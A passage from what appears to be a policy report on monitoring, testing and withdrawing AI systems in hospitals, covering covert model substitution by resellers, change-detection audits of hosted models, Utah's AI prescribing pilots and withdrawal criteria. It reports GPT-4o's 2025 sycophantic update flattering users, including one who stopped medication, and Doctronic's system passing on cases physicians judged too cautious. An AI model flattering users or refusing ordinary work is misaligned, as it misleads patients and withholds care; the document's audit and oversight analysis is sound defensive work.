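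Unofficial resellers are an extreme case. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services that claim to resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical examination benchmark, through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of three resellers. On a legal benchmark, the gap was 40 to 43 percentage points.

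Some resellers appeared to be supplying a different model from the one they advertised. In 11 of 24 cases, the answers looked more like another model's. The model that two resellers sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small, freely available model. Most hospitals would not knowingly buy from such a reseller, but a hospital's software supplier might, and the hospital would have no easy way to tell.

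### When a developer's own service goes wrong

Buying directly from the developer doesn't guarantee consistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three separate faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. At worst, they affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice that one fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September.

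Anthropic's routine evaluations didn't catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, as it explains in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. A hospital would want similar rules, so it would probably face the same problem. A fault in a minority of requests is also hard to see in an overall score, as are poor results in a small group of patients.

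Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second episode, in March and April 2026. It affected the programming assistant Claude Code and two related products. Customers who used the models directly were unaffected, so the problem was in the software and instructions around the models.

| Change | Intended effect | What went wrong | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
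| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Faster answers | Users found the answers less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March: deletion of old reasoning when a user returns after an hour | Faster restart | The deletion repeated at every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful | 10 April |
| 16 April: instruction to keep final answers under about 100 words | Less wordy answers | Scores on one evaluation fell 3% | 20 April |

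The second change got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The third passed several weeks of internal testing, and the drop appeared only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback.

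These were programming products, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about medicine. But a hospital could easily make the third change itself by adding a line to the model's standing instructions asking for shorter answers. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and it plans to introduce risky changes gradually.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

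Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, often with effects that tests of the intended task don't reveal. *SafeTune (2026)* describes a small Llama model that researchers trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical examination fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. But it refused only 57.5% of harmful requests on a standard test, compared with 87% for a reference version without the medical training. It also began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs, although nothing in the training material was meant to teach it to do so.

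One repair method raised the refusal rate to 72% in about three seconds of computing, with little effect on the medical score. In a separate run at full strength, the same method cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. A repair therefore needs as much testing as the original fine-tuning.

Medical versions of larger models can also score lower on safety than the originals. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests the medical safety of models in multi-turn Japanese conversations. A medical version of Qwen3-8B scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for the original. The drop was bigger for a model four times the size, from 6.40 to 4.85.

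Even training with no medical content can affect a model's safety. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), researchers trained a model on 400 examples of one-sentence news summaries. Its summaries improved, but a measure of safety drift, scored by another AI model, rose by 4.5 percentage points in Korean (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 7.2). For a different model, fine-tuning raised the Korean measure by about 14 points, while random weight changes of the same size caused no detectable rise. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

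Medical fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. On the high-risk medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a fine-tuned model called UltraMedical scored 60 percentage points worse than its original on a measure of unsafe behaviour. Another, Aloe-Beta, whose training included examples of safe answers, scored 36 points better than its original. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, and Aloe was less safe than its own.

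The two studies may have used different versions, and they set different tasks: one asked medical questions, and the other had models control a robot attendant. Results also depend on which original a variant is compared with, and Aloe-Beta may have improved partly because its base model had little safety training. An overseer can't infer a variant's safety from its model family or from one test of another task.

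Most of these tests count refusals or unsafe answers rather than clinical errors. A note-taking system might still work well with a lower refusal rate, but the same change would matter far more in a chatbot for patients, because some of them will ask about overdoses.

### The same software in different hospitals

Two hospitals can run the same version of a model with the same settings and still get different results. The best-known case is a model from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2023 research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Lyons and colleagues compared its accuracy at nine hospitals in one American network and found that it varied considerably. The model tended to be less accurate at hospitals where sepsis was more common and patients had more coexisting illnesses. That version is now old, but the earlier review of 86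 radiology systems, most of which did worse on outside data, suggests that the problem isn't limited to Epic.

Even if the model is equally accurate at both hospitals, a larger share of its alerts will also be false where sepsis is rarer. Sending both hospitals' systems the same test cases would not reveal these differences, because the software would give the same answers. The overseer has to test the system on each hospital's own patients or, as a first warning, compare how often it raises alerts at each site.

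### Comparing answers without knowing the right ones

Giving each copy identical prompts works well for detecting differences in the software, and the tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from the hosted copy with answers from a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own machine.

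Because a model's answers vary at random, a single difference proves nothing. The test asks whether answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources. It breaks each answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Call that count *k*. If *r* and *r*′ are two answers from the reference, and *a* and *a*′ are two from the hosted copy, the distance between the sources is

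average *k*(*r*, *r*′) + average *k*(*a*, *a*′) − 2 × average *k*(*r*, *a*).

Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, as do two hosted answers, but a reference answer and a hosted answer match at only 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. To check whether that could be luck, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

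With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting compression or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-generated). It also detected fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on computer code when the prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 hosted copies of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test, and found that 11 differed from the published weights. All of Perplexity's copies failed and all of Together's passed. Liang co-founded Together, though according to the paper the company had no advance knowledge of the work.

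*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the method less support. For smaller models, the test's chance of detecting compression stayed below 20%. The researchers also measured large distances between copies of the same model, even with a reputable host, and attributed them to differences in the software that runs the model. Such distances don't prove that the host has swapped the model, though a hospital may still want to know about them.

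### Checking every hour

A test that costs $1 is cheap once but expensive every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by using the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they ask for one token of output. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the test averages them over several requests. If *ā*ᵢ and *b̄*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens, the statistic is

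*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|.

As before, shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how large *S* could be by chance. The test can detect one step of fine-tuning on one example. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues.

The researchers monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months and identified 37 probable changes, or nearly one per model per year. All but three involved models with published weights. They also asked four hosts about earlier changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

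Only 23% of the hosted models they could reach returned probabilities. A later method by some of the same researchers, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answer. It looks for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, so only one appears.

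Each check asks for three answers to each of five such prompts. If the model hasn't changed and the two tied answers to a prompt are equally likely, the chance that all three answers match is 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. Hourly checks would cost about $2 a year and distinguish changed models from unchanged ones with a c-statistic of 0.9.

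In a 23-day trial, eight of 53 hosted models appeared to change. Together confirmed one of the changes in a public notice. It had redirected requests for an older model, Mistral 7B, to a different model with twice as many weights. Software that requested Mistral 7B by name would have kept working, but with answers from a model the software's owners had never tested.

Such frequent checks need a strict threshold to keep false alarms rare. In their four-month study, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

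### How a fault can escape the tests

Hardly any real user sends the single letter "x", so a dishonest host could recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns about this kind of evasion and proposes a test that can use ordinary prompts. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the host and about 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then checks where the host's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common across prompts. But the tester has to run the model too, which is impossible if its developer keeps the weights secret.

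*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require access to the model's weights. It repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, and compares the picks with reference answers, because different models tend to pick different options. A test takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, plus the one-off cost of collecting the reference answers. In simulations, the test could also estimate what share of requests a host was sending to a cheaper model. That estimate assumes that the host treats test requests like any others, which a dishonest host might not do.

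Using real clinical cases makes a test harder for a model to recognise, and would also make it harder for a host to pick out from ordinary requests. These tests cost more because the prompts are longer.

Honest hosts can also make testing harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through the service OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there more expensive. Some services hide a model's reasoning, so the tester can't see its first token.

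A short prompt may not trigger the fault. Anthropic's deletion bug affected only conversations that someone had left and resumed, so none of these checks would have caught it if they had used fresh conversations. Tests of the models alone would have missed all three of the 2026 changes. The hospital needs to run some test cases through the finished product, including long conversations and conversations that resume after a break.

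If the model's weights are secret, testers may only be able to compare the service with how it behaved at an earlier date. The test can then detect changes, but not faults that were there from the start.

### When a difference matters

None of these tests can show whether the hosted copy is worse. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between copies explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a programming test. When a host compresses a model, the wording of nearly every answer may change with little loss of accuracy.

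A test that identifies models by their style of answer identified the model at all three resellers as genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the same services scored 37% on the medical examination. The researchers couldn't determine why. An overseer who checked only the model's identity would have approved all three.

Even an accuracy test can miss differences between models if it is too easy or covers the wrong skills. One reseller appeared to replace GPT-4o mini with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.6%, but on competition mathematics it scored 3.3% and GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%.

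When an hourly check detects a change, it therefore makes sense for the overseer to give the reference and the instance the same few hundred clinical cases and see which gets more of them right. Outcome-based tests are still needed to detect faults that depend on the patients or on how staff use the system.

### A record for every instance

The comparison and any later investigation both depend on knowing exactly what was running. Evidence from hosts, developers and hospitals suggests that each instance needs a record with at least the following entries.

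| Entry | What to write down | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version, including the files that format prompts | The K2 repairs on vLLM changed those files and left the weights alone |
| Changes to the weights | Fine-tuning data and method, compression, later repairs | Harmless-looking training can weaken safety |
| Settings | Temperature, length limits, amount of reasoning | Wrong settings explained many of Moonshot's complaints |
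| Instructions and tools | Full text of the standing instructions, list of tools | One line about length lowered Claude Code's scores |
| Provider | Host, any reseller, serving software and its version | Hosts of the same weights had very different error rates |
| Site | Hospital, department, type of patient, intended users | Accuracy can vary between hospitals |
| Dates | When each entry took effect and when it ended | Investigators need to match incidents with versions |
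| Reference answers | Stored answers to fixed prompts, and scores on clinical cases | Later checks need something to compare with |

If the weights are available, the record should include a checksum, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A product name is not enough, as the redirected Mistral requests show. Every answer should be stored with the number of the record in force at the time, so that a hospital that discovers a fault can find the affected patients and see which earlier version it could go back to.

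Hospitals can record the instructions, tools and site themselves. For the rest, they depend on suppliers, some of whom won't discuss their changes even when asked. A purchasing contract could require advance notice of any change to the weights, settings or serving software, and the hourly checks would show whether the supplier was complying. The contract should also require the supplier to log which server handled each request. Even at the worst point of Anthropic's 2025 faults, at least 84% of Sonnet 4 requests were unaffected. Without such a log, a hospital would have to review all its patients to find those who might have been harmed.

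## What should trigger withdrawal, and what withdrawal involves

A hospital that finds its AI system has changed, or that the system's results have worsened, still has to decide whether to stop using it. That decision is easier to make well if the criteria are set in advance, before anyone has a product or a budget to defend. Utah's prescribing pilots are among the most detailed public attempts to set such criteria. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily lift particular state rules for one company, and it has used that power to let AI systems renew prescriptions and, more recently, issue new ones.

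### Three pilots and their pass marks

Doctronic runs the oldest pilot, which covers about 190 common drugs. A patient proves who she is, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in her health. The system then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

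The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the state published it as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026). It lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no level the system must reach. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but neither the company nor its patients can tell in advance what would lead it to do so.

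Legion's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and a Utah Department of Commerce summary of its terms gives pass marks. Nolla's system can write new prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin. The table takes the stages for Nolla's system from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the pass mark from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

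| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review everything afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random samples | Weekly samples |
| Agreement required | None stated | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

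A hard stop is a fact, such as pregnancy or suicidal thoughts, that requires the system to hand the case to a human. According to the state, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage of Nolla's pilot, which is a stricter requirement than the press account describes. Press accounts of Doctronic vary. According to one, physicians check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the contract requires them to check every case.

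Utah has since tightened Doctronic's terms. The system now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, and the state's approval, before that group can move to the second phase. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the contract's drug list, the first phase takes about 2,250 prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The state lets pilots run for at most three years. If only the requests the AI completed count, the first phase would take nearly that long at the same rate, even if requests were spread evenly across the groups.

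The original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether Utah extended it. The state's FAQ says that continuing would require a decision by the office, and gives no new end date. But Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients on 19 November, which suggests that the office extended the term.

### Agreement with whom, and about what

In Doctronic's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician to review a recommended renewal endorsed it 91% of the time, and that either the first or a second physician endorsed it 97% of the time. Physicians thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. The state considers overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome",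 according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Doctronic tends to quote the 97% figure, which is generous. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every renewal and, like the first, had questioned 9% of them. Both physicians questioned 3%, so the second would have questioned another 6% that the first had approved, and both would have approved only 85%. The same system can therefore score 97% if approval by either physician is enough, 91% if only the first physician's judgment counts, or 85% if both must approve. A pass mark means little unless the contract specifies which measure applies.

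Physicians also disagree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed among themselves. If that rate of agreement is about 91%, a system exactly as good as a physician would almost never pass Legion's 98% test. Physicians may disagree less about Legion's short list of drugs, but Utah can't know whether 98% is difficult or impossible to meet until it measures how often two physicians agree on Legion's cases.

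The American College of Physicians (2026) made a more basic objection in a June letter to Utah's medical board, arguing that agreement rates can't by themselves establish that the system is safe to work alone. It wants evaluators to check whether the system misses clinically important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or does worse for some groups of patients.

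The objection is strong, because Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient on a blood-pressure drug has started to faint when she stands up. If the system doesn't ask about it and she doesn't mention it, the physician sees a routine request and agrees with the system's mistaken decision to renew the drug. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

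The college also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. This can make an unsafe system look better. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers notice three of every five errors, they disagree with it in 3% of cases. If they get tired and notice only one in five, they disagree in 1% of cases. Agreement has then risen from 97% to 99%, though the system is still wrong in 5% of cases.

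An overseer can measure this by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a pharmacy, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would also help if a clinician interviewed a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes. Both checks cost more than counting agreements, but a few dozen interviews would probably reveal more about missed symptoms than another thousand endorsements.

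### What a 98% rule can detect

Suppose, generously, that every disagreement is a real error and that reviewers miss none. Legion needs *over* 98% agreement on 250 requests, so it can have at most four disagreements, since five would make exactly 98%. If the system's true disagreement rate is *p*, its chance of passing is

Σ C(250, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 4,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 250. The second stage works in the same way, with at most nine disagreements in 1,000.

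| True disagreement rate | Passes the first stage | Passes the second stage | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |

The first stage stops most systems that are wrong 3% of the time, but lets through nearly half of those that are wrong 2% of the time. The second stage catches almost all of these, but only after the pharmacy has received the prescriptions. A system with a 2% error rate would send out about 20 disputed renewals among its next 1,000.

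The state could reduce that number without changing the pass mark by stopping a system at its tenth disagreement, when it can no longer pass. At a 2% disagreement rate, that happens after about 500 cases on average, which would avoid the remaining 500.

Rare, grave errors are a much bigger problem for the rule. An error that occurs once in 500 cases has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 250. Reviewers would need about 1,500 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If it did appear, it would count as one of the four disagreements the 98% rule permits, the same as a physician's request for a more recent blood test.

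Doctronic grades its disagreements by risk on a published scale. In the first few months it rated none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Grading disagreements is better than only counting them, but the company assigns the ratings itself, and a few hundred cases can't rule out an error that occurs once in 500.

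Nolla's rule against missed hard stops comes closer to what is needed, because a single failure blocks the system's progress. But whether the rule catches a faulty system still depends on who signs up. If one applicant in ten has a hard stop, 100 patients include about ten, and a system that misses a tenth of all hard stops has a 35% chance of getting those ten right. Testers can instead write 500 imaginary requests, each with a pregnancy or a dangerous combination of drugs, and run them all in an afternoon. Outside testers who tried to manipulate Doctronic's system found weaknesses, though the state thinks its safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

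In the last phase, sampling a percentage of renewals yields too few cases when volume is low. At its 2026 pace, Doctronic's AI completes about 65 renewals a month, so a 5–10% sample is three to seven cases. A full year of 10% samples would have about a 15% chance of including an error that occurs once in 500 renewals. For a service with 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would have a 63% chance of including one in the first month. A minimum number of cases would work better than a percentage, at least until the service grows.

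### How much suspicion is enough

Reviews and outcome statistics can show that a system is more or less likely to be faulty, but they rarely prove it. So the overseer has to decide how likely a fault must be to justify withdrawing the system, and that depends on what patients would get instead.

Let *s* be the rate of harm with a sound system, *b* the rate with a faulty one and *f* the rate with the fallback, meaning whatever care replaces the system. Leaving a faulty system running costs *b* − *f* per patient. Withdrawing a sound one costs *f* − *s*. If *q* is the probability that the system is faulty, withdrawal does less harm when

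*q*(*b* − *f*) > (1 − *q*)(*f* − *s*), which simplifies to *q* > (*f* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*).

Suppose a system treats 1,000 patients a day and harms one of them if it is sound and five if it is faulty.

| Fallback | Patients harmed per day by the fallback | Extra harm per day of delay, if the system is faulty | Extra harm per day of a false alarm | Withdraw if the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
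| Previous version of the software | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Clinicians with time to take the cases | 2 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Weeks of waiting and missed doses | 4 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| No care at all | 6 | None, because stopping adds harm | 5 | Never |

These thresholds set the limits for a sequential test. If one instance in 100 is faulty to begin with, the likelihood ratio must reach about 5 to justify going back to the previous version, about 33 to justify handing the patients to clinicians and about 300 to justify leaving them waiting. An overseer who uses one limit everywhere will act too slowly at a hospital with a good fallback and too quickly at a rural clinic without one.

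The numbers give all harms equal weight. If the suspected fault could kill people, the overseer should give those harms more weight, which raises *b* and lowers the threshold. The formula also leaves out the one-off burden of switching, which matters little for a busy service but more for one that handles two renewals a day.

If Utah withdrew Doctronic, patients would return to ordinary prescribing, which has its own faults. When the state considered whether Doctronic should need access to records from patients' usual clinics, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the pilot with the information that clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. Ordinary practice is also the right comparison when deciding whether to withdraw the system. Doctronic argues that patients often go without their medicine because renewals are so much trouble.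 It has an interest in saying so, but the American College of Physicians, which opposes letting the system work alone, also warns that interrupting treatment can cause serious harm.

### The warnings before OpenAI's rollback

OpenAI acted late in April 2025 even though it had an excellent fallback. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication.

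OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. Before the release, standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no measure of flattery to weigh against the favourable results and went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

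On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Three days from release to rollback is fast by medical standards, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

The trial's results were also misleading because people enjoy flattery, so a measure of how much users like a model may well improve as the model becomes more flattering. The same could happen with a health chatbot that tells patients what they want to hear. By the reasoning above, OpenAI should have delayed the update on fairly weak evidence, because the previous version was still running and keeping it for another week would have done very little harm. The company has since said it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the numbers look good.

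### Matching the action to the evidence

Most of the sanctions that boards and hospitals use against doctors have a counterpart for AI, and software allows one that medicine lacks.

| Action against a doctor | Counterpart for an AI system | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor must approve procedures | A clinician approves each answer before it takes effect | A fault is possible but the evidence is weak |
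| Conditions, or reduced privileges | The hospital blocks certain drugs, tasks or patients | The fault affects cases that the software can reliably recognise |
| None | Rollback to the previous version | The trouble began with a known change |
| Interim suspension | The hospital switches the instance off during an investigation | Grave harm is possible and nobody knows the cause |
| Erasure or revocation | The developer retires the variant or base model everywhere | Nobody can fix the fault, or the supplier hid it |

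The milder actions need less evidence because they take less away from patients. If a clinician has to approve every answer, patients still get the system's help, so a false alarm mainly wastes clinicians' time. At two minutes a case, this review would take about five minutes a day for Doctronic at its 2026 pace, but 33 hours a day for a system that handles 1,000 cases daily. A busy service can therefore review every answer for only a few days unless it also accepts fewer patients.

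Utah has used or planned for several of these actions. Under the rules for pilots like Nolla's, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system immediately goes back to having physicians review every case. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Officials refused because physicians were already reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Physician review is a reasonable safeguard against an obviously wrong renewal, but a weaker one when the system never asked about a symptom.

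The state has also narrowed Doctronic's scope by taking two drugs off its list. Butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, can cause dependence. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Removing a drug is a precise remedy because software can always block a name on a list. Blocking "complicated patients" is much less reliable because the system has to recognise them first, and it may do that badly.

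Rollback is usually the best choice when the trouble began with an update. However, the hosting provider may no longer offer the older version, and that version may have a fault that the update was meant to fix. Before rolling back, the hospital should run both versions on the cases that led to the concern, which takes minutes.

Ending a pilot altogether is legally simple. Under the contract, Doctronic loses its exemption once the state gives notice, and the ordinary rules on prescribing apply again. For a lesser breach, the contract provides a slower process. The state asks for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem, and cancels the agreement if the plan is inadequate.

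### Patients after the switch-off

Switching off a prescribing system stops new mistakes but doesn't correct the wrong prescriptions it has already issued. A patient whose 90-day renewal was wrong may go on taking the drug for three months. Withdrawal therefore has to include finding the patients whom the fault could have affected and having a clinician check them, starting with those at greatest risk. This should be feasible for Doctronic, which must log every decision its system makes, if the log also records which version of the system made each decision.

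Other patients lose a service they relied on. Doctronic's contract includes no arrangements for patients whose next renewal is due after the pilot ends. Those who have just renewed have 30 to 90 days to find a physician, but someone whose renewal is due tomorrow has one day. If the system may have a fault but isn't dangerous for everyone, the company could stop accepting new patients at once and have physicians handle existing patients' renewals for the next 90 days.

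People can also become attached to a particular system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and some described losing a companion or a source of emotional support. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers and promised plenty of notice before any later removal. This was the same model that OpenAI had rolled back to a less flattering version in April.

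Users' protests against a withdrawal are poor evidence that the system was good for them, and shouldn't stop an overseer from withdrawing a dangerous system. But a patient who has talked to a mental-health chatbot every night for a year may be at risk when it disappears. A hospital needs to plan for this before it discovers a fault, so that it has a message ready to explain what has happened, can offer patients a human to talk to and can contact the most vulnerable first.

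### Conditions for coming back

A suspended doctor may have to retrain and then work under supervision before practising freely again. Utah's rules set out what triggers a return to full physician review for pilots like Nolla's, but not when that review should end. Without a test for ending it, full review could stop because the physicians are tired of it, or continue long after someone has fixed the fault.

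A reasonable test of a repair would require the developer to explain what caused the failures, since a fault that vanishes without explanation may come back. The repaired system should correctly handle the cases it failed before, as well as new cases of the same kind that the developer hasn't seen. It should also pass the general tests again, in case the repair damaged something else.

The number of fresh cases needed depends on how rare the fault must be. If a system makes no errors in *n* cases, the overseer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. That means below 1% after 300 cases without an error, and below 0.1% after 3,000. The cases should be ones that could trigger the fault. If the system missed drug interactions, 300 requests that involve interactions are much better evidence than 3,000 ordinary ones.

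Results from the wards are less reliable at this point, because regression to the mean can make an instance look better even if nobody has changed anything. The overseer should also bring the instance back in stages, with full review of the first few hundred cases.

The same rule ought to apply when a developer changes a system that has never failed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to cases where it was too cautious. That could help patients, but the system would also approve cases it used to pass to a physician, which are probably the hardest ones. The contract provides for regular updates but doesn't require the review to start again after one. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warns of this kind of "scope creep" because a vendor may be able to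 change a tool substantially after its adoption with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. If Doctronic tunes its system after 240 reviewed prescriptions, ten more should not be enough to move it to the next phase.

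## Who has the power and the motive to withdraw

A threshold for withdrawal has no effect until somebody acts on it. In medicine, people have sometimes known for years that a doctor was dangerous while the doctor went on treating patients.

### Colleagues who know

*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports survey responses from 1,891 American doctors in seven specialties. Of these, 17% had first-hand knowledge of an incompetent colleague in their own hospital or practice, and one-third of those who knew had not reported the colleague.

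If three colleagues each had a two-thirds chance of reporting, and decided independently, all three would stay silent one time in 27. Silence is probably more common than that, because the most common reason for it was the belief that somebody else was dealing with the problem, which is easier to believe when more people know. Other doctors thought that nothing would come of a report, or feared retribution. The doctors were also describing their own conduct, so the true reporting rate may be lower than two-thirds.

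### Boards that rarely remove anyone

What happens after a report depends partly on where the doctor works. *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards* (Harris and Byhoff, 2017) found that disciplinary rates in 2010–2014 differed about fourfold between states. Public Citizen's ranking for 2021–2023, which counts only serious actions, also shows large gaps. Doctors in one state are unlikely to be four times as dangerous as doctors in another, so much of the difference probably comes from the boards' budgets, legal standards and willingness to act. A high rate doesn't prove that a board is good, because the board may be disciplining the wrong people.

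In *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims* (2019), Studdert, Spittal and colleagues followed 480,894 physicians and found that more than 90% of those with five or more paid claims continued to practise. Their odds of leaving medicine were 45% higher than those of physicians with no paid claims. They were no more likely than others to move to a new area, but they had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice, where no colleague is likely to notice a mistake.

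### Ian Paterson

Ian Paterson was a breast surgeon in the English Midlands who worked for the Heart of England trust, part of the National Health Service, and treated private patients at hospitals owned by Spire. He invented or exaggerated people's risk of cancer and then performed surgery they did not need. He also performed what he called a cleavage-sparing mastectomy on some women who did have cancer, which left breast tissue behind and could allow the disease to return. In 2017 a jury convicted him of wounding ten patients, and he later received a 20-year sentence.

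Two investigations examined who had known about Paterson's malpractice. The lawyer Ian Kennedy reviewed the trust's response in 2013, and Graham James, a former bishop of Norwich, chaired the government's *Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020).

| When | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Good Hope Hospital, his previous employer | Suspended him for a time after concerns about an operation. Heart of England hired him in 1998 |
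| 2003–2004 | Colleagues who treated the same patients | Reported incomplete mastectomies. An internal report recommended changes, but little happened |
| 2007–2008 | More colleagues, including a new surgeon | Raised the alarm again. The trust told him to stop the cleavage-sparing operation but let him keep operating |
| 2007–2008 | Spire | Learned of the trust's concerns and let him continue |
| 2011 | The trust, then Spire | Stopped him from working |
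| 2012 | The General Medical Council | Suspended his registration |

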